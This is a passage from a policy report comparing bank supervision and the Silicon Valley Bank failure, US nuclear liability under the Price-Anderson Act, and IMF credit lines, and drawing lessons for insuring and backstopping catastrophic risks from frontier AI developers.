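This addresses time inconsistency. In the 1980s, regulators facing an insolvent savings institution could put off closing it in the hope that another year would improve matters. The 1991 law removes much of that choice, although the FDIC's *Formal and Informal Enforcement Actions Manual* (2022) still lists grounds for an extension. The law also aims to close a bank while some of the owners' money remains, which should make closure cheap enough for the government to go through with it.

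A similar test governs emergency loans. Under *The Primary and Secondary Lending Programs*, a bank with an overall rating of 1, 2 or 3 and at least adequate capital can normally get "primary credit" from the Federal Reserve for up to 90 days, with no questions asked. A weaker bank can get only "secondary credit", which costs half a percentage point more, usually lasts overnight and comes with closer oversight. The Federal Reserve (2002) expected that screening banks this way would reduce the need to question each borrower, and so make banks more willing to borrow.

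The arrangement is almost the opposite of constructive ambiguity, because a bank can read the conditions in advance and knows its own rating. It is closer to what Bagehot wanted, but it usefully adds an inspection of the borrower by examiners before the panic starts.

### Do the warning signs come early enough?

Capital tends to be a late indicator of a bank's trouble. In 2011 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, reviewed banks that had entered prompt corrective action for lack of capital since 2008. It found that every one that then failed had cost the insurance fund money. The law that created prompt corrective action was supposed to prevent most losses to the fund. One reason it did not is that banks can be slow to record losses on bad loans, so a bank that reports 2% capital may have none.

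Ratings can respond sooner because examiners see how managers behave as well as what the accounts show, but they go out of date. The economists Rebel Cole and Jeffery Gunther compared CAMEL ratings (the system then had five parts) with a statistical model based on banks' published accounts. The model usually predicted a bank's survival better if more than about six months had passed since the last examination. Risk-based premiums partly reflect this, since the FDIC's model uses regularly updated accounts. A model built on past failures may still miss a bank that fails in a new way.

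Regulators and their critics disagree about which parts of the rating deserve most weight. On 4 December 2026 the FFIEC (2026), the council of American bank regulators, announced the first comprehensive revision of CAMELS in 30 years. It keeps the six parts but concentrates on risks that would materially affect a bank's finances. The regulator of national banks will use the old version until it adopts the changes itself (Newsroom America, *OCC Comptroller Gould Backs FFIEC Revisions to CAMELS Rating System*, 2026). Rossi (2026), in *Proposed CAMELS changes would ignore time-tested warning signs*, objected to the earlier draft because it reduced scrutiny of management, which can reveal trouble before the accounts do. Scott (2026), in *In the CAMELS system, the problem is measurement, not management*, thinks regulators lack agreed evidence and measures for judging managers. The failure of Silicon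 Valley Bank in March 2023 gives some support to both criticisms.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology companies and their investors. Its assets grew from $71 billion in 2019 to over $211 billion in 2021 as start-ups deposited the money they had raised. SVB put much of it into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. More than 90% of its deposits exceeded the insurance limit, so its customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble.

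SVB's ratings barely reflected its risk. Every year from 2017 to 2021, examiners rated the bank 2 overall, or "satisfactory", and gave its liquidity a 1. According to the *Executive Summary* of the Federal Reserve's own review, SVB had broken its internal limits on interest rate risk on and off since 2017. In April 2022 it dealt with one breach by changing the assumptions in its model. One standard measure of stable funding made its deposits look safe because it did not distinguish a few large, nervous customers from many small ones.

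Examiners had noticed weak management as early as 2018. According to the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* (SVBFG was the bank's parent company), examiners kept the management grade at 2 because profits were strong and the weaknesses had not yet caused losses. That reasoning defeats much of the purpose of grading management separately.

A larger team took over SVB's supervision in 2021 and found serious problems within months. It considered a downgrade that autumn, but officials decided they needed more evidence to overturn a rating only a few months old. They postponed the new ratings until August 2022, when SVB's overall and management grades fell to 3. Supervisors then spent more than seven months drafting an agreement that would have required SVB to fix its weaknesses, and had not delivered it when the bank failed. SVB had 31 open supervisory findings at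 that point, about three times as many as similar banks.

On 8 March 2023 SVB announced a $1.8 billion loss on bonds it had sold and a plan to raise capital. Customers withdrew over $40 billion the next day, and managers expected them to withdraw more than $100 billion the day after. California's regulator closed the bank on 10 March.

None of the automatic rules had stopped SVB. It counted as well capitalised, partly because the rules let it leave falling bond prices out of its regulatory capital. Under the stricter rules that applied before the Federal Reserve relaxed them in 2019, its capital would have been $1.9 billion lower. Even those rules would have left out a further loss of roughly $15 billion, almost as much as its parent's entire equity, on bonds that SVB said it would hold until they matured. SVB also kept its access to primary credit after the downgrade to 3, but it had trouble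 using it because it had not tested its ability to borrow in 2022 and did not have enough collateral ready.

The Federal Reserve blames SVB's managers first, but also its own slow supervisors, weaker rules and a change of policy after 2018. Staff told the reviewers they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more proof before acting. The Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023) acknowledges that the review benefited from hindsight and took less than seven weeks. The reviewers had not supervised SVB, but they were judging their own institution. The Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) also found that supervision had not kept up with SVB's growth.

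Testimony to the House Oversight Committee (2023) argues instead that examiners already had considerable powers but behaved too much like management consultants and neglected the basic financial risks that sank SVB. The Federal Reserve's list of open findings partly supports this. Six of the 31 concerned liquidity and only one interest rate risk, while many dealt with computer systems and data. But examiners had identified the bank's poor liquidity planning sixteen months before the run. More attention to financial risk would have helped less if each supervisory step had still taken most of a year.

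### Who paid for the uninsured deposits?

The 1991 law normally requires the FDIC to deal with a failed bank in the way that costs its fund least, which usually leaves uninsured depositors with losses. It allows an exception when following this rule would seriously threaten the financial system. Two-thirds of the FDIC's board and two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's board must recommend the exception, and the Treasury secretary must approve it after consulting the president. On 12 March the government used this systemic risk exception to protect every depositor, but not shareholders, at SVB and at Signature Bank in New York.

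The FDIC put the cost of covering the uninsured depositors at about $16 billion and recovered it through a special premium, most of which was paid by banks with large uninsured deposits. This spared taxpayers, but it made other banks pay for a risk that SVB had taken.

The Federal Reserve opened a new lending programme on the same day. Its *Bank Term Funding Program FAQs* (2023) limited the programme to institutions eligible for primary credit, so the ratings still determined who could borrow. But the loans were more generous, because the programme valued a bank's bonds at face value even if rising interest rates had made them worth much less. Banks that had taken the same kind of risk as SVB therefore gained the most.

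### What automatic rules depend on

Prompt corrective action works only because regulators have a number, capital, that they can compare across banks and that a court would accept. Banks report it every quarter, and examiners can check it on site. When it falls below a threshold, the law specifies what officials must do next. The system therefore depends heavily on how capital is measured. SVB's supervisors had plenty of access and regular data, but the triggers were tied to a measure of capital that left out most of the bank's losses.

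The weaknesses that examiners did see had no comparable trigger. Examiners had to build a case for a downgrade, and the old rating stayed in place until they did. A rule could instead require supervisors to justify waiting. If a bank left a serious finding unresolved for a year, its rating might fall automatically unless supervisors recorded a reason for an exception. But examiners who knew the consequences might hesitate to record serious findings at all.

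Regulators of frontier AI developers would start without an accepted measure of safety to use as bank regulators use capital. They would also face a more severe version of the problem that SVB's growth created for its supervisors. The grade SVB earned as a smaller bank shaped how a new supervisory team saw it after it had tripled in size. Similarly, a developer could earn a good grade for one model and keep that grade when releasing a far more capable one, unless the grade expired with each new model.

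## What does government-backed nuclear liability suggest for AI?

In both nuclear power and frontier AI, serious accidents are too rare to give regulators much of a record, and the harm comes from the accident itself rather than from a bankruptcy. Bank regulators, by contrast, can watch a bank's capital fall before it fails. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear power the most direct parallel among the industries it examines, with the caveat that the sources and likelihood of catastrophe are less clear for AI. The United States has offered nuclear operators state support on published terms since 1957, which is long enough to see what the government got in return.

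### Why insurers would not cover reactors

In the 1950s the American government wanted private companies to build nuclear power stations. Electricity companies saw a chance of profit, but also a small chance of an accident whose victims could claim more than the companies owned. Insurers normally set prices from records of past losses, but there were none for reactors. Insurers can approach some new risks by selling small policies and waiting to see what claims arrive. Trout points out that they cannot do this when the first claim might be ruinous, so they tend to stay out of the market. Without affordable insurance, most electricity companies refused to build.

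The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 ended the deadlock by capping reactor operators' liability. Insurers pooled their money to offer about $60 million of cover per reactor, and the government promised up to $500 million more. The pool, now called American Nuclear Insurers, is still the only seller of nuclear liability insurance in the United States.

The law attaches this protection to the licence that every commercial reactor operator must hold from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) explains that the NRC must limit each licence holder's liability for radiation damage to the public. The NRC sets the limit at the most insurance the industry can obtain and indemnifies the operator against awards above it, meaning that it promises to pay damages the operator would otherwise owe.

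In return, the operator must buy the insurance and accept all the liability, even if a supplier caused the accident. After a severe release of radiation, it must also give up most of its legal defences, which makes it strictly liable, so victims do not have to prove that it was careless.

### Who pays after an accident

| Layer | Who pays | Maximum for one accident |
|---|---|---|
| First | The site's private insurance | $500 million |
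| Second | All operators, up to $158 million per reactor | About $15 billion from 95 reactors |
| Surcharge | All operators, up to 5% more | About $0.75 billion |
| Anything above about $16.3 billion | Congress decides | No fixed amount |

The first layer of insurance is cheap. The average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025, or 0.22% of the cover, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. Operators pay into the second layer only after an accident has used up the first. They pay at most $24.7 million per reactor each year, so collecting the full amount would take more than six years.

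*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes the government as the insurer of a third layer, but the law for large reactors is less definite. It commits Congress to consider whether victims need more help, but does not set an amount or name a source of money. This resembles constructive ambiguity, except that the victims bear the uncertainty. The operator knows it will not have to pay more, so the ambiguity gives it no reason to be careful.

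The gap between the damage from an accident and the limit on liability could be large. Media reports cited by the Congressional Research Service put damage to the public from the Fukushima accident, which involved three reactors, at more than $90 billion. Liability for a similar accident in the United States would be limited to a combined $47.8 billion.

In 2024 Congress extended the NRC's authority to cover new reactors until the end of 2065, 40 years later than before. Previous expiry dates had given Congress regular occasions to revise the terms, as in 1975, when it added the second layer of coverage. A government that wants to tighten its terms as it learns more about AI would do better with a much shorter period.

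### Did the arrangement make reactors safer?

If an accident at one American reactor does $90 billion of damage, insurers pay the first $500 million. The operator then pays about $166 million for harm to the public, or 0.2% of the damage, and the owner of every other reactor pays the same, however careful it has been. The operator at fault will lose far more from its wrecked reactor, which gives it a strong reason to be careful, but that loss does not depend on how many people the accident harms.

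The second layer therefore gives operators more reason to worry about one another than about their own liability. This had little effect at first. Trout notes that operators became liable for one another's accidents in 1975 but set up no effective body to police themselves until after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. Operators probably saw the payments as a remote prospect, since they would owe them only after a disaster.

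Three Mile Island tested how quickly the system could compensate people. Insurers gave evacuated families money for living expenses, and some families later returned what they did not spend. The insurers also reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. They eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, roughly half of the $140 million then available in the first layer. The last lawsuit ended in 2003. No American accident has used up the first layer, so the second has never been used.

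The accident also persuaded operators that another accident anywhere could turn the public against all of them. They set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants, gives them confidential grades and spreads good practice. INPO relies mainly on peer pressure, but in practice a company must belong to it to keep its licence. The NRC requires each site to carry at least $1.06 billion of insurance for stabilising and cleaning up a damaged reactor. Only Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by the electricity companies, currently sells this cover, and it insures only INPO members. NEIL also uses INPO's inspections to help set its premiums.

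*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) recounts how INPO brought about the dismissal of one plant owner's chief executive and chief operating officer. The two had ignored warnings, which INPO then shared with the company's board and the NRC. The warnings were effective partly because the NRC could shut the plant.

A shared reputation can also encourage secrecy. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging information about both companies began to come out. Other plant owners pressed for a settlement, and the case ended abruptly.

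The liability insurers' contribution is harder to judge. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and charges higher premiums for those that do badly. Its ratings broadly agree with the NRC's reports and INPO's safety scores. But its inspections did not prevent the accident at Three Mile Island, the worst in the American nuclear industry's history, even though it was already insuring the plant.

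The insurers may have judged the overall risk better than the government did. Trout cites a 1981 study that inferred from their premiums that they expected serious core damage about once in 400 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year), while a government-commissioned report had estimated once in 20,000. A 1992 study of actual accidents found the insurers' figure closer to the truth. At that rate, though, one of today's 95 reactors would suffer core damage about every four years, and no American power reactor has suffered any since 1979. Reactors have probably become much safer, but tougher regulation, INPO and the insurers all changed how operators worked over that period, and nobody has convincingly separated their effects.

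### Is the cap a hidden subsidy?

Critics of the Price-Anderson Act say it subsidises nuclear power, because operators do not pay to insure damage above the cap. Estimates of the subsidy vary widely. In 1990 the economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell put it at about $22 million per reactor a year under the rules Congress adopted in 1988. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes reworked the calculation in 1998 and got about $2.3 million. The Congressional Budget Office used a figure of about $600,000 in 2008.

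Nobody can measure the subsidy precisely, and estimates vary widely, because its size depends on the chance of a disaster that has never happened in the United States. As a rough illustration, an accident that did $90 billion of damage would exceed today's single-reactor limit by about $74 billion. If such an accident happened once in 100,000 reactor-years, the uncovered damage would average $740,000 per reactor a year. If it happened once in 4,000, the average would be $18.5 million.

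Defenders of the system reply that licensing, not liability, keeps reactors safe. The NRC reviews a reactor's design before anybody builds it, inspects the reactor while it runs and can revoke its licence, so operators have strong reasons to take care even if they would never pay for the worst accident. This reply is fairly persuasive for nuclear power, and it fits the case of the dismissed executives. But if the defenders are right, the cap is only as safe as the licensing. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes a proposal that may be the biggest change to reactor licensing in a generation. If the new rules are too lax, the liability cap will not adjust to compensate.

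The government also charged a fee for its indemnity and, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, has made a modest profit on the arrangement. As with the bank rescues, the profit does not show that the price was right. The fee was a fixed multiple of a plant's maximum power output, so an operator could reduce it by building a smaller reactor but not by running a reactor more safely.

Another part of the act gives the government more control over the conduct of the contractors that run the Department of Energy's nuclear sites. The department indemnifies them for their entire liability, up to $16.6 billion per accident, but it can fine them for breaking safety rules even if no accident follows. Their staff and directors can also face criminal penalties for knowing and wilful violations. An AI developer with a government indemnity could face similar penalties for skipping a required test.

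### Charging for an indemnity by risk

Several proposals would adapt the nuclear liability system to AI. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes charging developers for the protection they get because the government cannot credibly refuse to help after a disaster. Every developer that uses more than a set amount of computing power to train a model would have to buy a government indemnity and pay a fee for each training run.

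A government agency would estimate how much harm various disasters would do, and experts, including the developers, would estimate in a regular survey how likely those disasters were. If the experts thought a training run had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, a fee equal to the expected damage would be $100 million. If they thought the chance was 1 in 1,000, the fee would be $1 billion.

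Developers would have a reason to understate the danger. To counter this, Trout proposes a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, which pays people more for answers that are more common than the group predicted. Suppose experts must say whether the yearly chance of a certain disaster exceeds 1%, and also predict how others will answer. On average they predict that 20% will say yes, but 35% do. Saying yes then scores ln(35/20), or about 0.56, and saying no scores ln(65/80), or about −0.21. People who hold an opinion tend to expect more agreement with it than others do, so an honest answer has the best chance of being more common than predicted.

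This works only if respondents expect most others to be honest. Trout would therefore make sure that independent experts greatly outnumbered developers, punish collusion and perhaps ignore a developer's own answers when setting its fee. Honest experts can still all be wrong, and the method rewards them for reporting what they believe, whether or not it proves accurate.

Trout recommends basing the fee on computing power, adjusted for how efficiently the developer uses it. In his sample survey question, respondents judge how dangerous a model trained with a given amount of computing power would be. A fee based only on this would have the same flaw as the nuclear fee, because a developer could pay less by training a smaller model but not by making the same model safer. To fix this, the survey would also need to ask about each developer's safeguards.

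Trout would spend some of the money on safety research through quadratic financing, which sets a project's total funding at the square of the sum of the square roots of its private contributions. If only one developer contributes, giving $4 million, the project gets no public money. If four developers give $1 million each, the total is (1 + 1 + 1 + 1)² = $16 million, of which the government pays $12 million. The formula rewards research that several developers find useful but might each leave to their rivals otherwise.

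### Making developers insure one another

Trout's 2025 article gives private insurers the central role. He proposes requiring only the few developers at the frontier to insure against named catastrophic risks, with at least about $2 billion of cover each. He would not let them buy the policy from a captive, an insurer the developer owns, because a captive would have little reason to challenge its parent.

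The market does not offer such policies. Insurers told Trout that a few of them might sell cover of a few hundred million dollars at a yearly price of 6–10% of the limit, roughly 27 to 45 times the rate for a reactor. He expects them to refuse to cover more than $500 million. He would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual like NEIL, and threaten to make insurers create a pool like American Nuclear Insurers if the developers did not. A mutual would probably be cheaper, and developers could lend it engineers who understand the technology. At 6–10%, cover of $2 billion would cost each developer $120–200 million a year, which the leading ones could afford.

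Trout's case for a mutual is good, but nuclear operators had two advantages that AI developers lack. They mostly sold electricity in separate areas, so sharing a plant's safety problems did not help a direct competitor. Their plant designs also changed slowly. AI developers compete for the same customers and release new models constantly, so an inspection can go out of date within months. Trout acknowledges that competition law and mistrust would make cooperation difficult, and that insurers have been badly surprised by risks they had not considered, such as the attacks of 11 September 2001.

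*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) keeps the nuclear system's three layers but changes what they do. Developers would have to buy private liability insurance, an industry-run pool would cover frequent, non-catastrophic losses, and the federal government would reinsure catastrophic ones. In the nuclear system, the industry's layer covers rare accidents too large for one site's insurance. Shifting those losses to the government would weaken developers' main reason to police one another.

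Stetler presents insurance as a way to avoid both rigid regulation and a licensing system that must predict which models will be dangerous. Developers would have to meet changing safety criteria to qualify for cover. That is attractive for a technology that regulators struggle to keep up with, but it discards the kind of regulation and licensing that defenders of the nuclear system credit with keeping reactors safe.

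### A backstop in stages

The argument for state help has become more urgent as insurers withdraw. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a report that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. Specialist policies cover at most about $50 million per customer. OpenAI reportedly has only about $300 million of cover, and Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion settlement from its own funds.

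CSIS wants Congress to prepare a layered federal backstop and introduce it in stages. The government would first collect data on AI incidents and find out which losses insurers will not cover. It would then commit its own money, to be used only after the industry's ran out, so that developers and insurers still had something to lose. CSIS mentions an industry sketch with about $500 million of private cover and a shared pool in the low tens of billions. A $20 billion pool would cost five developers $4 billion each, whereas the nuclear pool spreads a similar sum over 95 reactors. Developers could probably pay their shares only over several years, and one already in financial trouble might not pay at all.

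Congress would also have to define what triggers the backstop. Radiation can be measured, but *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) predicts disputes over what counts as an "AI incident". If a criminal uses several models and a biology textbook to make a weapon, it may be very hard to say which developer's pool should pay. CSIS wants the law to specify the type of failure, the size of the loss and the official who decides. It cites a $1.4 billion dispute, which took years to resolve, over whether an insurance exclusion for acts of war applied to a 2017 cyberattack.

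The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey doubt that the market needs this help. They argue that worries about insuring AI will prove exaggerated or unwarranted, because existing policies already pay some claims and a specialist market will grow. CSIS replies that if they are right, the backstop would never pay out and so would cost nothing. But a backstop can change behaviour just by existing, as approval for aid seems to have done at the banks Duchin and Sosyura studied. The better defence is Trout's point that an explicit backstop at least lets the government charge for its help and set terms.

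### Strict liability without a cap

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, takes the opposite approach in its model bill, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (July 2026). It would make developers strictly liable if a frontier model killed at least 100 people, seriously injured at least 500, significantly disrupted critical infrastructure or did at least $1 billion of property damage. The harm could come from one event or build up over 12 months. The bill would cover general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

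If several developers had helped create the model, victims could claim the full amount from any of them. A developer that published a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run it, would remain liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes. The bill would also cancel contracts that shift the cost to customers. The institute's summary includes neither a cap on liability nor a duty to buy insurance.

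The choice between a cap and full liability matters most for rich developers. In the example from the start of this report, a $1 billion precaution cuts the chance of a $200 billion disaster from 2% to 1%. The table shows how much this precaution saves the developer on average.

| Developer's assets | No cap | Cap of $16 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $300 billion | $2 billion | $0.16 billion |
| $50 billion | $0.5 billion | $0.16 billion |

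Only the rich developer without a liability cap has enough reason to pay for the precaution. A cap set at the nuclear level would remove that incentive. It would make less difference to the poorer developer, which would skip the precaution with or without a cap.

Trout's defence of caps in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* does not apply to one this low. He argues that a cap does little harm if it is well above what the company could pay, and suggests that raising it far beyond about $200 billion would not make anyone more careful. He also points out that insurers may refuse cover or charge unaffordable prices if their exposure has no limit. But the cap need not equal the insured amount, since a law could require $2 billion of insurance and leave the developer liable for the rest, up to everything it owns.

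The institute's approach has a different weakness. It relies on developers fearing a lawsuit after a catastrophe, so it provides no inspector beforehand and no guaranteed fund for victims. A start-up with few assets, or a founder who is sure the model is safe, may ignore the threat of a lawsuit. Compulsory insurance would turn part of that distant liability into an annual premium the developer must pay.

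### Reactors had a licence to attach it to

An electricity company that dislikes the terms of the Price-Anderson Act cannot simply run a reactor without them, because it needs the NRC's licence.

The United States has no comparable regime for AI, since developers do not need a federal safety licence to train or release a frontier model. According to CSIS, an Illinois law of July 2026 requires developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, but this reporting duty does not require them to get permission to train or release a model. The Trump administration has used export controls to restrict two of Anthropic's models. The government can therefore intervene against particular models, but export controls do not provide for routine inspections or compulsory insurance.

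The nearest proposal is the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026. It would require the largest developers to hire private verifiers to audit their risk management and report to federal officials. The verifiers would need a licence, but the developers and their models would not. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects to letting developers choose who checks them.

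Compulsory insurance could substitute for a licence if the law banned developers from training frontier models without it. An insurer could then stop a reckless developer from operating by refusing to cover it. But Trout's fallback is to force unwilling insurers to offer cover, and he regards halting AI development for lack of insurance as a hollow victory. Congress would have to decide whether the pool could still turn a particular developer away. If it could not, the insurer could influence the developer's conduct only through the price of the policy.

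## Should conditions be set before or after trouble starts?

A nuclear operator must accept the government's terms before it can run a reactor, whereas the banks and carmakers of 2008–2009 were given terms only after they got into trouble. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) has tried both approaches. It lends to member governments that run short of the foreign currency they need to pay for imports and repay debts. Most of its loans use ex post conditionality, meaning the borrower accepts terms in return for help once trouble has started. In 1999 and 2009, the IMF created credit lines with ex ante conditionality, which a country can use only if it met the terms beforehand.

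### How an ordinary IMF loan works

A government that wants a loan agrees a programme of policies with IMF staff, and the Executive Board, which represents the member countries, approves it. The IMF then pays the money in instalments. Before each payment, staff check whether the country has met its targets, such as a limit on government borrowing or a minimum level of central bank reserves. If the country has missed a binding target, the Board can waive it and allow the payment. Otherwise the programme stops until both sides agree how to correct the problem.

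Egypt's $8 billion IMF programme is a current example. EnterpriseAM's *IMF completes fifth, sixth reviews of Egypt's USD 8 bn loan program* reports that completing the fifth and sixth reviews released $2 billion. The next review, which the IMF published in August 2026, included requests for waivers and for changes to the targets.

In *Compliance, defiance, and the dependency trap*, Reinsberg, Stubbs and Kentikelenis studied 763 programmes from 1980 to 2015. They found that 512 (67%) were suspended because of serious failures to comply, and 291 never resumed.

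Reinsberg and colleagues partly blame the conditions for interruptions. A programme whose first year included no structural conditions, such as privatising state companies or ending price controls, had about a 40% chance of interruption. With 43 such conditions, the most in the sample, the chance was 89%. Countries with deeper problems probably receive more conditions, and statistical controls may not fully account for this. But a government that must reorganise its civil service and sell its companies within a few years has many chances to fail.

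Reinsberg and colleagues found that an interruption also lowered investors' ratings of a country and raised its borrowing costs, which can push the government back to the IMF. The average borrower had six programmes over the period, and only one programme in ten went to a first-time borrower.

An interruption means that a government broke its terms, but also that the IMF withheld money, so these figures don't show that the IMF's conditions are empty threats. How long the IMF withholds the money matters just as much, and that depends partly on who the borrower is.

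### The Meltzer Commission's case for prequalification

In 1998 the US Congress agreed to provide more money for the IMF, with conditions. One was an outside review of the IMF and similar institutions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *IMF Reform and the International Financial Institutions Advisory Commission*. The International Financial Institution Advisory Commission (2000) is usually called the Meltzer Commission, after its chairman, the economist Allan Meltzer. It proposed that the IMF act as something close to a lender of last resort for emerging economies that had met clear conditions in advance. For instance, their banks would need enough capital, and their governments would have to publish when their debts fell due.

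A country that had qualified could borrow quickly in a panic, without first negotiating its economic policies. Qualification would also reward prudence when governments are deciding how much to borrow. Under an ordinary loan, a careless government may leave its successor to accept the harsh terms. The proposal resembles Bagehot's rule of lending freely against good security, but it also requires a record of good conduct.

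The reward for qualifying depends on what happens to countries that do not qualify. Suppose that a government faces a 15% chance of a crisis, and that the unpopular measures needed to qualify would do it 10 units of harm. A crisis does it 50 units of harm if it has qualified, and 200 if it has not and the IMF refuses to help. Qualifying prevents 0.15 × (200 − 50) = 22.5 units of harm on average, so the government takes the measures. But if it could still get an ordinary loan that reduced the harm from a crisis to 90, qualifying would prevent only 0.15 × (90 − 50) = 6 units. That is less than the harm from the measures, so the government would not take them.

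Prequalification is still subject to time inconsistency, because someone has to refuse help to the countries that failed to qualify. The Meltzer Commission made an exception for crises that threatened the global economy, so the largest countries could expect help however they had behaved. The IMF has in any case kept its ordinary loans.

### A credit line that nobody used

When the commission reported, the IMF already had a credit line of roughly this type. It had created the Contingent Credit Line in 1999, after financial crises in Asia and Russia spread to countries with sound policies. A country that met demanding criteria could arrange a line in advance and draw on it if hit by a crisis that began elsewhere.

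No country applied, so in November 2000 the IMF relaxed the rules and cut the initial interest surcharge from 3 percentage points to 1.5. The IMF's *Review of Contingent Credit Lines* (2003) reports that staff then examined 15 countries in depth and judged seven potentially eligible at one time or another. Mexico nearly applied but decided against it, partly because it feared the credit line would push up its exchange rate.

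IMF staff thought the main obstacles were an "entry problem" and an "exit problem". The entry problem was the same stigma that discourages banks from asking for emergency loans. Suppose investors think 20% of governments are in hidden financial trouble, and that 60% of those would apply for a line, compared with 10% of the healthy ones. Out of 100 governments, 12 troubled and 8 healthy ones would apply. Investors who learned only that a government had applied would raise their estimate of the chance that it was in trouble from 20% to 60%. The IMF's approval would reassure them only if they trusted its assessment.

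The exit problem was that a country might later lose its eligibility. Investors would read this as a sign that its policies had deteriorated and would charge it more to borrow. They might draw the same conclusion if a country chose not to renew, so even a government that felt safe had reason to worry about leaving.

Countries also doubted that they would get the money. The Board had to decide separately whether a crisis justified a payment, and it would normally release only a third of the total at first. The IMF could set conditions for the rest. A country that applied would therefore have accepted the stigma without being sure of prompt help.

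IMF staff suggested publishing a list of every country that qualified. This would have reduced the entry problem, because a country could appear on the list without applying. But many of the IMF's directors strongly opposed the idea because investors might turn against the countries left off (IMF, 2003). The list would also have made every later removal public.

The credit line expired on 30 November 2003, after support for extending it fell well short of the required 85% of votes. Some directors believed that it had encouraged better policies even though nobody used it, but that seems very hard to test. Many of the countries that might have qualified had built up reserves and let their exchange rates move more freely. This was quite a good outcome in terms of moral hazard, since those countries were relying on their own precautions.

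### The Flexible Credit Line finds users

The IMF tried again in 2009, during the global financial crisis, with the Flexible Credit Line. A country that qualifies can draw the money at any time, and the IMF imposes no further conditions when it does. The IMF's *Flexible credit line (FCL)* (2023) sets out nine criteria:

- a sustainable position in trade and payments with other countries
- flows of foreign capital that come mostly from private investors
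- a record of borrowing on international markets on good terms
- fairly comfortable reserves, if the country wants the line as a precaution
- sound public finances, including sustainable government debt
- low and stable inflation
- a sound financial system
- effective supervision of that system
- transparent and reliable data

A country need not do well on all nine criteria, but a serious weakness in one will usually disqualify it unless something offsets the weakness, such as a correction already under way. So IMF staff still have to use judgment.

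| Country | Period with a line | Latest line |
|---|---|---|
| Mexico | Since 2009 | About $24 billion |
| Colombia | 2009 to 2025 | $8.1 billion |
| Chile | Since 2020, with a short break in 2022 | $11.8 billion |
| Morocco | Since 2023 | $4.5 billion |
| Costa Rica | Since 2025 | $1.5 billion |

Poland also had a line from 2009 to 2017, and Peru had one from 2020 to 2024. Countries have rarely drawn on these lines. When Mexico renewed its line in 2019, its finance ministry pointed out that the country had never used the money, according to LatinNews' *In brief*. Colombia drew $5.4 billion in 2020 because of the pandemic.

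The guarantee of quick money probably explains much of the difference from the earlier credit line. The timing may also have helped, because in 2009 every government had an obvious outside reason to want insurance, so applying revealed less about its own finances.

The annual fee is low and depends on the size of the line relative to the country's quota, its financial stake in the IMF. Costa Rica's line is three times its quota. It pays 0.15% on the first $1 billion and 0.30% on the other $500 million, a total of $3 million a year. Like the nuclear indemnity fee, the charge does not rise if the country becomes riskier, so any incentive to be prudent has to come from the qualification test.

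The IMF's *Review of the Flexible Credit Line, the Short-Term Liquidity Line* (2023) found that its precautionary credit lines had improved market sentiment and helped countries cushion shocks during the pandemic. The IMF was judging its own product. It had also chosen these countries because their policies were strong, so some would probably have done well without a line. Only a handful of its roughly 190 members have ever had one. Most countries that get into serious trouble could not have qualified and still depend on ordinary loans.

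Peru let its Flexible Credit Line expire in May 2024 and did not ask for another. Mexico has shrunk its line in stages from about $88 billion in 2017, and the IMF (2025) stated at the latest reduction that Mexico still met all the criteria. Chile had more trouble leaving. It moved to a smaller, $3.5 billion credit line in 2022, but the New Bagehot Project records that it returned to the Flexible Credit Line three months later because economic conditions were rapidly getting worse.

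### Colombia loses its line

Colombia is the clearest test of the exit problem. *Flexible Credit Line by the International Monetary Fund*, an explanation by Colombia's central bank, Banco de la República, describes the line as an endorsement of excellence in the eyes of the international community, so losing it would hurt the country's standing abroad.

The IMF renewed Colombia's flexible credit line in April 2024. That year the central government's deficit rose to 6.7% of GDP, above its official target. On 26 April 2025 the IMF (2025) made Colombia's continued qualification depend on two reviews of its economy, which suspended its access to the money. The IMF did not declare Colombia unqualified, but *IMF suspends Colombia's flexible credit line amid fiscal concerns* (Aranguren Hernández, 2025) reports that the country's bonds fell sharply. Colombia cancelled the line on 1 October.

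The suspension did not cause an immediate currency crisis. The central bank, Banco de la República, put its reserves at $65.5 billion, about eight times the lost credit line, in *Cancellation of the Flexible Credit Line with the International Monetary Fund* (2025). But the public finances kept getting worse. Silva's *Colombia Turns to the IMF* (2026) reports that a new president ordered talks with the IMF in September 2026, only weeks after his finance minister had ruled them out. The government expected a deficit of 7.2% of GDP in 2026 and 9.4% in 2027.

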